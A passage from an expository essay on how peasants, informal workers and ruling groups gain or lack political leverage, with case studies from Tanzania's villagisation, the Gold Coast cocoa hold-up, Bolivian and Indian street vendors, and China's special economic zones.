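England also ran short of labour after the Black Death of 1348, but serfdom did not return. Domar had no economic explanation that he trusted. He suggested that English landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. Legal attempts to restrict movement were half-hearted and failed. Villagers could then obtain higher wages and lower rents by moving, or threatening to move, to another employer. They gained no say in Parliament, but competition between landlords partly served the purpose that organisation serves in Gehlbach's model.

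Domar admitted that his theory could not predict what a government would do. Free land can produce independent farmers as easily as serfs, and serfdom can outlast the labour shortage that led to it. Klein and Ogilvie tested his theory against evidence from Bohemia and concluded that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom there, although politics could matter too.

### Tanzania's "uncaptured" peasants

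In *Beyond Ujamaa in Tanzania* (1980), the political scientist Goran Hyden argued that many African peasants could still withdraw from the market and the state. He attributed Africa's poverty partly to capitalism being too weak to break up older rural societies, whereas scholars on the left usually blamed its global power. Peasants worked their own land, fed themselves, and turned to relatives and neighbours for help, an arrangement he called the "economy of affection". They could retreat into it when officials offered bad prices or gave unwelcome orders. Hyden called them "uncaptured", because the state needed their crops more than they needed anything from the state.

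In *Are African peasants self-sufficient?*, Kasfir (1986) replied that these peasants were already tied to markets. A family that grows all its own food may still need cash for cloth, salt, hoes, medicine and school fees. It can sell less for a while, but going without these things is a hardship that grows as people come to depend on them.

Members of a household also differ in their ability to withdraw from the market. An old Zambian woman told the historian Maud Shimwaayi Muntemba that her husband gave her 20 kwacha whether the family had sold 100 bags of maize or 300.

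Tanzania's resettlement campaign was a severe test of Hyden's claim. In 1967 President Julius Nyerere began urging scattered farmers to move into *ujamaa* ("familyhood") villages, where they would farm partly in common and the state would provide schools, clinics and water. By 1973 only about 2 million people had joined, roughly 15 per cent of the population, and that November Nyerere made living in villages compulsory. By 1977 about 13 million people lived in registered villages. Many of these villages were existing settlements that officials had simply registered, but by the usual estimates at least 5 million people moved.

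Soldiers, militiamen and party officials forced many Tanzanian peasants to move. They loaded families onto lorries, and in many districts they burned or pulled down houses so that nobody could return. Tanzania had one legal party, and voters could usually choose between two of its candidates for each parliamentary seat, but the government never asked them to vote on the move.

Farm output suffered. The state bought about 106,000 tonnes of maize in 1972–73 but only about 24,000 in 1974–75, and the country had to import large amounts of grain. Drought was partly responsible, and farmers may have sold some of the missing maize privately. State purchases recovered within a few years. Cashew production did much worse, falling from about 145,000 tonnes in 1973–74 to less than 20,000 in some years of the late 1980s. Many farmers now lived too far from their trees to look after them, though low official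 prices and a fungal disease also did a lot of damage.

Hyden was right that officials had little control over production. Villagers did as little as they could on the communal fields, and the government largely gave up on communal farming. But being able to feed themselves did not protect them from the largest decision any government had made about their lives, because soldiers could drive to their farms.

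The lost crops hurt the government, but foreign donors supplied food and money, which let it carry on. Soviet peasants had won a change of policy in 1921 after planting less, but many had also taken up arms.

### The cocoa hold-up of 1937–38

Cocoa farmers in the British colony of the Gold Coast (now Ghana) withheld their crop in a more organised way and with a definite demand. They grew over 40 per cent of the world's cocoa exports on about 300,000 small farms. According to the Commission on the Marketing of West African Cocoa (1938), a British inquiry, cocoa growing in West Africa was still largely "an accessory to subsistence agriculture". Many growers could therefore eat for some time without selling any cocoa.

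Thirteen European firms shipped about 98 per cent of the crop. In 1937 all but one agreed to pay the same prices and to divide their purchases in fixed proportions for four years. A firm that bought more than its share had to hand the excess to the others at an average price, so it had no reason to outbid them. The firms promised to pay the full market value, less their costs and a reasonable profit. But the world price, which had reached £57 a ton in January, fell again that autumn as American demand weakened, and many farmers blamed the agreement. The colonial secretary told the British Parliament that the evidence pointed to "misapprehensions" on the farmers' part (Hansard, 1937).

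By early November farmers across the main cocoa districts were refusing to sell. Miles's *Cocoa Marketing in the Gold Coast and the African Producer* describes a series of such "hold-ups" in the 1920s and 1930s, which farmers reinforced by boycotting goods imported by the firms that bought their cocoa. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, earlier hold-ups in 1924 and 1930–31 had failed. This time the boycott exempted necessities such as sugar, kerosene and matches. The database reports that cocoa sales were 60 per cent below the previous year's level in October and 90 per cent below by February. Imported goods piled up in the firms' stores and in the customs sheds. Most of the firms lost business as both buyers and sellers, and the colonial government, which levied no income tax, lost customs revenue.

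By Olson's reasoning about collective action, the farmers on 300,000 small farms should have found it almost impossible to hold back their cocoa together, since each could gain by selling quietly. Chiefs largely solved this problem by sending criers to beat an iron gong and forbid sales under the chief's oath. Anyone who broke the oath could face trial before the chief. These orders had no legal force, and a senior official warned the chiefs of Ashanti not to enforce them. But a Gold Coast chief could lose his office without his people's support, unlike the village heads the Dutch installed in Java. *Capitalists and chiefs in the cocoa hold-ups in South Asante* (Austin, 1988) uses the episode to question how much wealth and authority chiefs had really lost under colonial rule.

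Many chiefs also had money at stake. Some were brokers, the African middlemen who bought cocoa for the firms, and the agreement was partly meant to curb brokers' profits. Brokers and richer farmers could afford to wait, while poorer farmers ran short of cash and their cocoa rotted. Critics told the commission that the chiefs had forced the hold-up on an unwilling majority. Some intimidation certainly took place, but it is hard to believe that chiefs could have kept so many farms from selling for months if most farmers had opposed them.

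The commission arrived in March 1938 and helped to negotiate a truce. On 28 April, almost six months after the hold-up began, the firms suspended their agreement and never revived it. A minister told Parliament that the suspension had ended the hold-up (Hansard, 1939). The firms also suspended a similar agreement in Nigeria, where farmers had sold their crop more or less as usual and so had not given up their income for the season.

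The Gold Coast farmers had won a veto over one private agreement, but they had little formal power to build on it. Councils of chiefs elected some members of the colony's Legislative Council, but British officials held the majority, and the governor alone made laws for Ashanti, which grew much of the cocoa.

The commission proposed an association through which farmers would market their cocoa together. Instead, according to Meredith in *The Colonial Office, British Business Interests and the Reform of Cocoa Marketing*, during the Second World War the Colonial Office imposed a marketing system that the merchant firms had designed, and later decided to make it permanent. The marketing boards grew out of this system, and the farmers, who had earlier broken up a buyers' ring, were left with only one legal buyer.

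## Why does the informal sector persist, and what political voice do its workers have?

Lewis expected growing modern firms to absorb the porters, street traders and casual workers of poor cities. Seventy years later, most of the world's workers are still in the informal sector, which consists of jobs and businesses outside registration, tax and labour law. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, expects there to be about 2.1 billion informal workers in 2026, according to Lennon's *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (2026). The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* puts their share of world employment at 57.9 per cent in 2025. That share rose by 0.3 percentage points in ten years, according to mind's *Informal economy and slow wage growth hamper decent work, ILO says* (2026). Informal workers make up nearly nine in ten workers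 in sub-Saharan Africa and about half in Latin America, but fewer than 4 per cent in northern, southern and western Europe.

Unlike most of the peasants in earlier cases, a street trader in Lima or Delhi can vote and lives near the seat of government. But she can rarely put pressure on anyone by refusing to work, because another trader would quickly take her place.

The term comes from the British anthropologist Keith Hart, who studied migrants from northern Ghana in a poor neighbourhood of Accra. His *Informal Income Opportunities and Urban Employment in Ghana* (1973) describes how rising prices and low wages drove them to rely on several sources of income. Economists at the time worried about mass unemployment in African cities, but Hart argued that the people no employer wanted were working, though often for low and erratic returns, according to The Memory Bank's *Informal Economy*. He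 presented the idea at a conference in 1971, and an ILO report on Kenya adopted it the following year, according to the European Commission's *Theories and concepts*. A third of South Africa's labour force is unemployed, but few people in poor countries can afford to go without work.

### Why has it lasted?

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto blamed the government for the informal sector's persistence. In his 1980s book *The Other Path*, he described Lima's informal traders as capable entrepreneurs whom regulations had shut out of the formal economy. His researchers needed 289 days to register a small garment workshop legally. If he was right, simpler registration should bring many firms into the formal sector and speed up growth.

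Governments in 160 countries have made registration cheaper or easier, with disappointing results. *Informality and Development* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2014) describes two experiments that help explain why. In Belo Horizonte, Brazil, researchers gave some informal firms information about registering, offered others free registration and a year's help from an accountant, and arranged for inspectors to visit a third group. Only the inspections had any effect, raising the chance of registration by 21 to 27 percentage points. In Sri Lanka, refunding the cost of registration changed nothing, but about half of the firms registered when researchers paid them two months' typical profit. Most of these firms could evidently have registered all along but did not think it was worth the taxes.

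La Porta and Shleifer think most informal firms are too unproductive to survive in the formal sector. They used World Bank surveys of workshops, small factories and similar businesses, which left out street pedlars. The average informal firm had 4 workers and the average formal firm 126. Value added (sales minus materials and energy) per worker in informal firms was on average 20 per cent of the level in formal firms, and 15 per cent in the median country. When they compared informal firms with small formal ones, the median was still 21 per cent, so size does not account for the gap. The workers had similar schooling, but 76 per cent of formal firms had a manager with a college degree, against 7 per cent of informal firms.

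On this view the informal sector should shrink as a country grows richer, and it does, but very slowly. La Porta and Shleifer measured the sector by the share of workers who are self-employed. Across 68 countries, each doubling of income per head was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in that share. At that rate, a country that starts at 50 per cent and doubles its income per head every ten years would need 60 years to reach the 20 per cent typical of rich countries. If its labour force also grew by 2 per cent a year, it would need 105 years.

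Peru's income per head doubled between 1990 and 2012, and the number of formal jobs rose from 5 to 8 million. But the labour force grew almost as fast as income per head, so the formal share of employment fell, and the incomes of the self-employed did not rise. Lewis had written that population growth could delay the turning point in this way.

De Soto and his critics may each be right about different firms. *Informality* (Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a model Ulyssea used to sort Brazil's informal firms into three types.

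| Type of firm | Share of Brazil's informal firms | What would bring it into the formal sector |
|---|---|---|
| Productive, but kept out by the cost of entry | 9.3% | Cheaper registration |
| Able to survive as a formal firm, but more profitable if it avoids taxes and rules | 41.9% | Stricter enforcement |
| Too unproductive to survive as a formal firm | 48.8% | Neither |

These shares depend on the model's assumptions, and Brazil is richer than most countries with large informal sectors, so the last group is probably larger in those countries. But the model fits the experiments well. It also shows why governments hesitate to enforce the law. An inspector cannot easily tell a tax dodger from someone barely getting by, and closing the business of someone barely getting by takes away a family's living.

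La Porta and Shleifer describe the two sectors as largely disconnected, and only 2 per cent of the informal firms in their surveys sold to large companies. But a survey of firms misses the people whom many formal companies employ off the books and the women whom many merchants pay to sew or roll cigarettes at home. When Mexican inspectors checked formal workplaces for unregistered workers, the firms registered some and let others go. A year later, their formal employment was 11 per cent lower than at similar firms that had not been inspected. Cheap street food and transport also help formal employers keep wages down, much as cheap grain did for Lewis's manufacturers. The modern sector therefore uses informal labour, though it seldom depends on any particular group of informal workers.

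### Do informal workers take less part in politics?

Political scientists long assumed that informal workers have little political voice. These workers are scattered among tiny businesses, seldom belong to unions and may prefer the state not to notice them. Some scholars used this assumption to explain why Latin America has weaker left-wing parties and less generous welfare states than Western Europe.

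The surveys give this theory little support. *Is the Informal Sector Politically Different?* (Baker and Velasco-Guachalla, 2018) compared formal and informal workers in 18 Latin American countries and found minimal evidence that informal workers were less engaged or further to the right. *Labor Informality and Its Political Consequences in Latin America* (Baker, Berens and colleagues, 2020) used a later survey that asked people directly whether their job paid into the pension system. Informal workers were 5 percentage points less likely to say they had voted, but the gap was statistically significant in only 7 of 17 countries.

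*Labor Informality and the Vote in Latin America* (Baker and Dorr, 2022) combines 41 estimates from six studies. Informal workers are about 7 percentage points less likely to vote than formal workers where overall turnout is 65 per cent, and about 4 points less likely where it is 85 per cent. Those who vote lean very slightly to the left of formal workers. One likely reason for the similarity is that many people move between the sectors during their working lives. Another is that in some countries as many as 30 per cent of couples have one partner in each sector.

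Baker and Dorr also found that the turnout gap is smallest where informal workers are organised. About a third of informal workers in Bolivia belong to a union or professional association, compared with a tenth in Argentina, and in Bolivia the gap disappears. This is a correlation across a few countries, so something else about Bolivia might explain both facts. Turnout is also a limited measure of voice, because people can vote and still have little political influence, as they did in South Africa's homelands.

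### Why officials help vendors to organise

Many street vendors organise, although by Olson's reasoning they should find it hard, because a vendor who never attends a meeting still benefits if the union keeps the police away. To find out why they organise, the political scientist Calla Hummel spent 14 months in Bolivia and Brazil, working as a street vendor and interviewing vendors and officials. *Disobedient Markets* (Hummel 2017) argues that officials often pay vendors to organise.

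Suppose a city spends $1,000 a week policing a street market. It might persuade a few vendors to run an association that allocates spaces and keeps the road clear, in return for favours worth $100 a week, such as good pitches and licences. The city would save $900 a week and gain somebody to negotiate with, and the favours would give the association's leaders a personal reason to do the work. Such leaders need not be well off. Rosa, who founded a vendors' union in La Paz, sold champagne to newlyweds on Saturdays for $10 to $50 and collected recyclable rubbish at night.

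The theory predicts that informal workers will be more organised where governments find enforcement more difficult, and three cities fit this prediction. La Paz has a weak city government and dense networks of vendors' unions. Neighbouring El Alto, whose government is even weaker, signed a ten-year agreement with its vendors' federation. São Paulo has a much more capable government, which sends police to clear the streets. Few of its vendors are organised, and some trade from cardboard boxes they can pick up when the police arrive.

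Leaders who get their privileges from officials may end up serving them, as many of South Africa's chiefs did. But in Bolivia, the vendors' organisations became strong enough to turn against governments.

### Bolivia's traders in national politics

Between 73 and 81 per cent of Bolivian workers are informal, depending on the survey. Bolivian Express' *Informal, but Organised* reports that the largest street workers' union in La Paz has about 1,800 members, all clothes vendors, and that there are hundreds of smaller unions. These unions belong to city federations and a national confederation. Many fine members who miss a march, and a vendor who falls out with her union may lose her pitch, so leaders can organise large marches at short notice.

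Geography also helps. La Paz, the seat of government, lies in a canyon, and El Alto sits on the plateau above it, across the main roads to the rest of the country. In October 2003 El Alto's traders, neighbourhood councils and labour unions blocked those roads to protest against plans to export natural gas. Soldiers killed about 60 people, but the blockade held and President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada resigned. Like the farmers camped outside Delhi, the protesters had power because they could block roads, whereas a halt in their trading would have drawn little notice.

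Evo Morales, who led the coca growers' unions, won the presidency in 2005. His party, the Movement for Socialism (MAS), allied with traders' organisations and put some of their leaders on its candidate lists, which gave informal workers representatives in parliament as well as a presence on the streets. The 2009 constitution promised special protection for self-employed workers and small traders.

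They did not always get what they wanted. To protect Bolivian manufacturers, Morales's government banned imports of used clothing, which thousands of traders sold. The traders protested, but the government kept the ban, and the trade continued through smuggling.

The traders have used their political voice most successfully to block government measures. At the end of December 2010 Morales raised fuel prices by up to 83 per cent, but protests centred on El Alto made him withdraw the increase within a week. In November 2021 traders' unions joined a strike against a money-laundering law that they feared would let officials pry into their savings and stock. The government, again led by the MAS, repealed the law after several days.

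A veto is less useful for getting something new, such as sick pay or a contributory pension, which most informal workers still lack. It may even make these benefits harder to pay for, since the organisations also resist taxes. The unions mainly represent traders with an established place to sell, and they may tell a woman who arrives from the countryside with a basket of fruit to move on.

The traders' influence did not depend on a single party. By 2025 Bolivia was in an economic crisis, and the MAS candidate won only about 3 per cent of the presidential vote. The eventual winner, Rodrigo Paz, had courted small traders with promises of cheap credit and "capitalism for all".

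### Tolerance as a favour

Most informal workers have no union that can shut down a capital city, but politicians may still want their votes. The political scientist Alisha Holland argues in *Forbearance* that this is why so many officials tolerate illegal vending and squatting. Holland defines forbearance as the "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law". Where welfare programmes are small or badly targeted, letting people trade on the pavement is a cheap way for a mayor to help them and show them support.

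A government that leaves vendors alone may be unable to remove them, as in Hummel's account, or unwilling to. Holland tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing districts in Lima, Santiago and Bogotá. *Why all the illegal street vending?* summarises the findings for a general audience. In Lima and Santiago, where each district elects its own mayor, officials carried out fewer operations against vendors in poor districts than the number of vendors would suggest. In Bogotá, where the whole city elects one mayor, a district's poverty made little difference. Differences in police or budgets would not easily explain this pattern. Both explanations can still be right, since a city may be too weak to clear a market completely but still choose where to try.

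Forbearance gives the poor something valuable, and they get it because they vote. But it makes them dependent, because a mayor who spares a market this year can clear it after the election. Holland adds that forbearance helps perpetuate the inadequate welfare policies that made it necessary. A family living off an illegal stall has less reason to demand unemployment benefit, and more reason to keep quiet about other matters.

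A government can quickly stop tolerating informal work, as Zimbabwe's did in 2005. Weeks after the cities had again voted for the opposition, it sent police to demolish market stalls and unauthorised houses. A UN envoy estimated that about 700,000 people lost their homes, their livelihoods or both. Traders who had worked in the open for years had no legal claim to bring, because their stalls had always been illegal.

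A right is different because the holder can claim it even when an official would prefer to refuse. A vendor with a right to her pitch can vote against the mayor and keep the pitch, provided that a court or someone else will make the city respect her right.

### SEWA and India's street vendors law

India's vendors have tried to gain rights where officials had only tolerated them. The lawyer Ela Bhatt founded the Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA) in Ahmedabad in 1972 for women such as vegetable sellers, porters and home-based garment workers. The authorities at first refused to register it as a trade union because its members had no employer to bargain with, but Bhatt argued that workers could unite for their own benefit without one. SEWA opened a bank for its members in 1974 and now has more than two million members.

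SEWA could not call an effective strike of vegetable sellers, so it relied on lobbying, protest and the courts. In 1989 India's Supreme Court accepted that the constitutional right to carry on a trade covered street trading. But the court allowed cities to regulate it and gave nobody a right to a particular spot, which is what a vendor most needs. SEWA and a national vendors' association campaigned for a statute. The court told the government in 2010 to pass one, and parliament passed it in 2014.

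The Street Vendors Act requires each city to survey its vendors and give them certificates, and the city may not evict any vendors until it has done so. A town vending committee helps choose the vending zones. Vendors elect at least 40 per cent of its members, a third of whom must be women. This gives vendors formal representation in decisions about their workplaces, although officials and other appointees can outvote them.

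The law relied on state governments and cities to carry it out, and many were reluctant. By 2019, 26 states had issued the necessary rules and 19 had adopted a detailed scheme, but only four had set up committees to hear vendors' grievances, according to the Centre for Civil Society (2022), a pro-market think tank in Delhi. In 2021, NDTV reported, a parliamentary committee found that several states had still not surveyed their vendors, formed vending committees or marked out zones. WIEGO, a research network on informal workers, notes that the parliamentary committee wanted the national government to check that vendors were getting their 40 per cent of the seats on the vending committees.

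The courts have helped less than the vendors hoped. The Centre for Civil Society reviewed 57 cases under the Act and found that 47 concerned evictions, and that judges typically ruled against the vendors or left things as they were. Some judges still relied on no-vending zones that cities had drawn before the law existed. The centre's *Do street vendors have a right to the city?* notes that cities also evicted people before surveying them, in clear conflict with the Act. Court cases are not a fair sample, since vendors whom the city leaves in peace have no reason to sue, but they do involve the people who most needed the law.

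The national government had more success with financial incentives. In June 2020, during the pandemic, it began offering small loans to vendors in states that had put the law's rules and schemes in place. An official told ThePrint that this pushed states to act, and Uttarakhand adopted its scheme that same month. Vendors gained more documents as a result, but Kapoor writes in *The Paradox of Progress and Stagnation* that a decade after the Act, certificates still offered little protection against arbitrary removal.

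## What happened when special economic zones outgrew their host economies?

In a special economic zone, the government changes the law only for businesses in a defined area, whereas officials often tolerate illegal street trading without changing the law. Most zones let firms import goods duty-free and charge them less tax, according to *Special Economic Zones*, a 2019 survey by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Many also offer quicker permits, easier access to land, and looser labour rules. Some discourage unions, although zone jobs often pay well for the area.

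Governments liked zones because they could try out new rules without applying them everywhere. Yusuf (2023), in *It Is Time to Do Away with Special Economic Zones*, explains that policymakers in the 1960s thought it impossible to abolish all their trade barriers and red tape at once, so they created enclaves instead. A small zone also provokes little opposition, because factories that depend on a protected home market have little to fear from a zone that exports everything it makes.

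### Shenzhen

China's first zones were a compromise between reformers and conservatives in the Communist Party, according to *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2013). The conservatives thought that renting land to foreign companies and letting them use cheap Chinese labour would sell out the country. In 1980 the government approved four zones on the south-eastern coast, far from Beijing and close to Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The largest was Shenzhen, on the Hong Kong border. The authorities soon built a fence more than 80 kilometres long between Shenzhen and the rest of China, and Chinese citizens needed a permit to enter.

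A foreign firm in a zone paid no tax for two years, 7.5 per cent of its profits for the next three, and 15 per cent after that. If it made a profit of 100 a year for ten years, it would have paid 97.5 in tax. Outside the zones, a foreign firm with the same profits would have paid 330, and a state firm 550.

Shenzhen's economy grew more than fivefold between 1980 and 1984, or by 54 per cent a year. The county already had over 300,000 inhabitants in 1979, though people often call it a former fishing village. By the 2020 census Shenzhen had 17.6 million. Its annual output, unadjusted for inflation, rose from about 200 million yuan in 1979 to 3.7 trillion in 2024, and overtook Hong Kong's in 2018.

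Local officials had unusual freedom to experiment, and some of what they did was illegal elsewhere in China. Shenzhen opened the country's first labour market, where firms could hire people on contracts instead of for life. In 1986 the national government required contracts for new workers in all state firms. In December 1987 Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of land. The constitution banned such deals, but the national legislature amended it four months later to allow them.

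The government gave 14 more coastal cities similar privileges in 1984. Conservatives regained influence after 1989, but Deng Xiaoping, the leader of the reformers, toured Shenzhen in early 1992 to defend the zones, which then spread inland. A 2008 law set a single 25 per cent profit tax for foreign and Chinese firms, which removed most of the zones' original tax advantage. Shenzhen still produces less than 3 per cent of China's output, so it did not outgrow the national economy in size. But the rules tested there replaced much of the planned economy in the rest of the country.

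### Landlords and tenants

Shenzhen's original villagers lost most of their farmland to the city, but each village kept some land for houses and workshops. Families built closely packed blocks of flats there and let them to migrants. In the 1990s the villages turned their collectives into companies, with the original families as shareholders. By common estimates, these "urban villages" came to house about half the city's people.

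The city had practical reasons to leave the villagers some land. It was short of money for compensation in the 1980s, and the villagers housed its new workforce at no public expense. Their land later gave them leverage, because a developer who wants to rebuild an urban village generally needs the owners' agreement. Tenants have no such protection, and in 2019 landlords in Baishizhou, an urban village of roughly 150,000 people, began giving their tenants notice so that a developer could rebuild it.

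Most of those tenants are migrants. The registration system that had kept villagers out of the cities under Mao now let them work there but not settle on equal terms. About two-thirds of Shenzhen's residents still have no local registration, which limits their access to state schools and subsidised housing. Migrants also had almost no formal representation. In 2008, when China had well over 100 million migrant workers, the National People's Congress admitted its first three, among nearly 3,000 deputies.

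Migrants' pay at first followed the Lewis model closely. According to an official survey in 2004, their monthly wages in the region around Shenzhen had risen by only 68 yuan in twelve years, while factories had hired millions of people. Then employers began to run short of young workers. Shenzhen's minimum wage more than tripled between 2004 and 2015, far faster than prices.

The shortage gave migrants leverage over pay but not the right to organise. In 2018 workers at Jasic, a Shenzhen maker of welding equipment, tried to form their own union branch. The company dismissed the organisers, and police detained them along with dozens of supporters, including students who had travelled from Beijing.

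### How much did the zones add?

Shenzhen might have boomed without special rules, because it lay beside Hong Kong when China opened to trade. Researchers have therefore compared cities that received a zone early with cities that received one later or not at all.

Alder and colleagues followed 276 cities from 1988 to 2010. They measured how each city's output changed after it got a nationally approved zone, compared with other cities in the same province in the same years. Output was about 12 per cent higher on average. The gain grew to about 20 per cent over ten years, then levelled off.

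The government may have picked cities that were about to do well anyway. To check this, Alder and colleagues looked separately at inland provinces, where the government mostly chose provincial capitals, and found a similar effect. They also found no significant gain in the years just before a zone opened. But their data start in 1988, after Shenzhen's first boom, so the 20 per cent is an estimate for the typical later zone, and we can't use it to work out how much of Shenzhen's rise came from its special status.

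Wang's *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013) compared cities that created zones in earlier and later rounds, and found that the zones also attracted new foreign investment without crowding out domestic investment. Wages rose by more than the local cost of living. The size of the increase in foreign investment per head is less certain. Wang's 2010 thesis, *Essays on incentives and Chinese economic reform*, put it at 58 per cent. Wang's *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (2019) put it at 112 per cent, and estimated that zones in neighbouring cities drew away 33 per cent. Later zones brought smaller benefits, probably because investors could easily move between so many similar places.

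*Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019) studied the zones China set up between 2005 and 2008. After two years, areas with zones had 49 per cent more output and 35 per cent more jobs than comparable areas without them, but wages were only 2.9 per cent higher. People could move to the new jobs from elsewhere, so employers did not have to raise pay much to fill them.

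### Reform without losers?

In Shenzhen, a fence separated the market from the plan, but in the rest of the economy reformers let the two operate side by side, often within a single firm. Qian (2002), in *How Reform Worked in China*, calls this the dual-track approach. A farm or factory still had to deliver a fixed quota at the official price, but it could sell any surplus at the market price.

The quotas stayed roughly constant while the market grew. The state bought 48 million tons of grain in 1978 and 51 million in 1988, while the harvest rose from 305 million to 394 million tons. Planned deliveries of coal rose from 329 million to 427 million tons between 1981 and 1989, partly because new state mines opened. Market sales of coal more than doubled over the same period, to 628 million tons. The plan's share of steel fell from 52 per cent in 1981 to 30 per cent in 1990.

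Qian, Lawrence Lau and Gérard Roland had earlier argued that a reform of this kind need not make anybody worse off. Suppose a steelworks has to deliver 100 tonnes to a machine factory at 100 yuan a tonne. It could make another 40 tonnes for 120 yuan a tonne, and a rural workshop would be willing to pay up to 170. The market price is 150. If the government frees all prices at once, the machine factory has to pay 5,000 yuan more for the same steel. Under the dual track, it still gets its 100 tonnes at the old price, and only the extra 40 tonnes sell for 150.

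| Gain or loss compared with the old plan, yuan | All prices freed | Dual track |
|---|---|---|
| Machine factory | −5,000 | 0 |
| Steelworks | +6,200 | +1,200 |
| Rural workshop | +800 | +800 |
| Total | +2,000 | +2,000 |

The total gain is the same, but under the dual track nobody has a reason to oppose the reform. The state has to enforce the old quota, because the steelworks would rather sell all its steel for 150. If some of the planned steel is worth only 130 a tonne to the machine factory, the factory can resell it at the market price, so the steel still goes where it is most useful.

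Resale also made some people very rich. Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects that the theory ignores those who bought goods cheaply in the state sector and sold them on the market, and traces much of China's present inequality to them. In the example, an official who diverts ten tonnes makes 500 yuan. If the machine factory needed that steel, it is worse off, and the argument that nobody loses fails. If it did not need the steel, nobody is worse off than before, but the official has taken a gain that could have gone to the factory. Anger at such profiteering contributed to the 1989 protests in Beijing.

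The same approach applied to jobs. Existing state employees kept their posts for life, while most new hires got contracts. By 1994 about 84 million people still had permanent state jobs, somewhat more than in 1978. Over the same period, jobs outside both farming and the state sector grew from 49 million to 205 million.

The new firms competed with the old ones, and by the mid-1990s many state factories survived only on state bank loans they could not repay. From 1997 the government closed, merged or sold most of the smaller ones. By official count, state firms laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003. They had expected their employer to provide a job, medical care and a pension for life. Most got a small allowance for up to three years and help looking for work, but many of the middle-aged never found another steady job.

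Workers at loss-making factories had very little leverage, since a strike may even save the owner money. In March 2002 tens of thousands of workers marched in the north-eastern city of Liaoyang over unpaid wages and corruption at a bankrupt metal works. The authorities paid some of the money and prosecuted the factory's former manager, but they also jailed two of the protest's leaders, for seven and four years.

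After four decades of growth, Lau still called the dual track a "reform without losers" in a speech reported in CUHK Business School's *Chinese Economic Reform*. The claim is reasonable for the price reforms of the 1980s, and some of the laid-off workers eventually earned more elsewhere. But protecting workers from losses depended on the government honouring the old quotas and jobs. The workers could not make it do so once their factories became a burden, so the dual track postponed their losses by fifteen or twenty years.

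### Mauritius, and the zones that stayed small

Mauritius depended almost entirely on sugar when it became independent in 1968. Two years later it created an export processing zone, a legal status that a factory anywhere on the island could hold. Zone firms imported their materials duty-free and paid little tax. They could also dismiss workers more easily than other employers could, and for years the zone's minimum wage was lower for women than for men.

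Hong Kong clothing firms came to Mauritius partly because it had preferential access to European markets, and local sugar families invested their profits in the zone. By 1990 the zone employed about 90,000 people on an island of roughly a million, and unemployment had fallen from about a fifth of the workforce in the early 1980s to around 3 per cent. The economist Dani Rodrik pointed out that the zone had created new opportunities without removing protection from existing manufacturers, much as the dual track did in China. In 2006 the government began taxing all companies at 15 per cent and ended the zone as a separate regime.

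Mauritians had more say in this than workers in Shenzhen did. They could join independent unions, and in 1982 they voted out the party that had governed since independence. The government also taxed sugar exports for decades and spent heavily on free schooling and health care.

Few zones have changed their countries this much. UNCTAD counted 79 zones in 1975 and nearly 5,400 in 2018, almost half of them in China. It found many partly empty and many others operating as enclaves with few local suppliers. African governments adopted zones late and had 203 in operation by 2022, according to VoxDev's *Special economic zones in Africa*.

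Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries*, measured the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries. Few zones publish usable figures, so the study used satellite readings of light at night, checked against data on jobs and firms. Between 2007 and 2012, the average zone grew at about the same pace as its country. Only 65 grew clearly faster, and about a quarter grew clearly more slowly. Larger zones and those near big cities tended to do better, but more generous tax breaks made no consistent difference. Light is a crude measure, since a factory may move into more valuable products without giving off more light.

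Frick and Rodríguez-Pose found in *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth* (2019) that a growing zone helps the surrounding area, but the effect weakens steadily with distance, up to about 50 kilometres.

### How the party kept control

By 2002 state-owned enterprises accounted for less than a quarter of China's economy, according to Qian, yet the Communist Party was as firmly in charge as before, partly because officials had a stake in the new firms from the start. In 1993 firms that belonged to local governments, many of them in villages and small towns, produced 42 per cent of industrial output, while private firms produced less than 15 per cent. The profits paid for roads, irrigation and schools, so local officials gained when the market grew. Most of these firms later became privately owned.

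The party has also kept the power to appoint provincial leaders and the heads of the biggest banks and state companies, so an ambitious official or manager has to please superiors in the party. Qian blames party control of appointments for the failure to reform large state firms, and calls that failure very costly. The party evidently accepted lower efficiency in exchange for control. It also changed its rules in 2002 to admit private business owners, which gave them a way to gain influence without organising against it.

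Private firms still depended on the state for finance. State banks held most of the country's savings, and the government controlled interest rates and the movement of money abroad. A tax reform in 1994 raised the central government's share of all revenue from 22 to 56 per cent in a single year, so Beijing also profited from the market's growth. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, that of Ma's payments company, Ant Group.

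Land was another source of power. The state owns all urban land, and for decades only local governments could convert farmland to urban use. They paid farmers modest compensation and sold the right to build for much more. The title of Qianqi Shen's 2014 paper, *From National Industrial Development Policy to Local Land Financing Instrument*, describes what happened to many development zones. In 2021 land sales brought local governments about 8.7 trillion yuan, though this income has since fallen sharply with the property market.

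The party also commands the army. In June 1989 it sent troops into Beijing against the protesters, and the troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. The government then cracked down on private businesses and political opponents. It reversed course on business within three years but never on political opposition.

The party therefore did not need the planned factories to stay in power, as long as it controlled things that every new business needed. But it has come to need the new businesses too. Officials say that private firms provide more than half of China's tax revenue and more than 80 per cent of its urban jobs. As the economy slowed, President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in February 2025. A law that took effect that May promised private firms fairer competition and protection from arbitrary fines, although the party still controls the appointment of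 the judges who would enforce it.

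## Have groups that began in control of the state kept it after losing economic weight?

China's Communist Party stayed in power as the economy changed because it kept control of the army, appointments and much of the land. Other ruling groups have had the harder task of keeping power while their own source of income shrank. Colonised villagers never controlled the state, so they are little help in judging what happens in such cases. The landowners of Britain and Prussia and the samurai of Japan all began in control. The landowners kept much of their position for generations, but the samurai lost theirs within about a decade.

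### Power in law and power in fact

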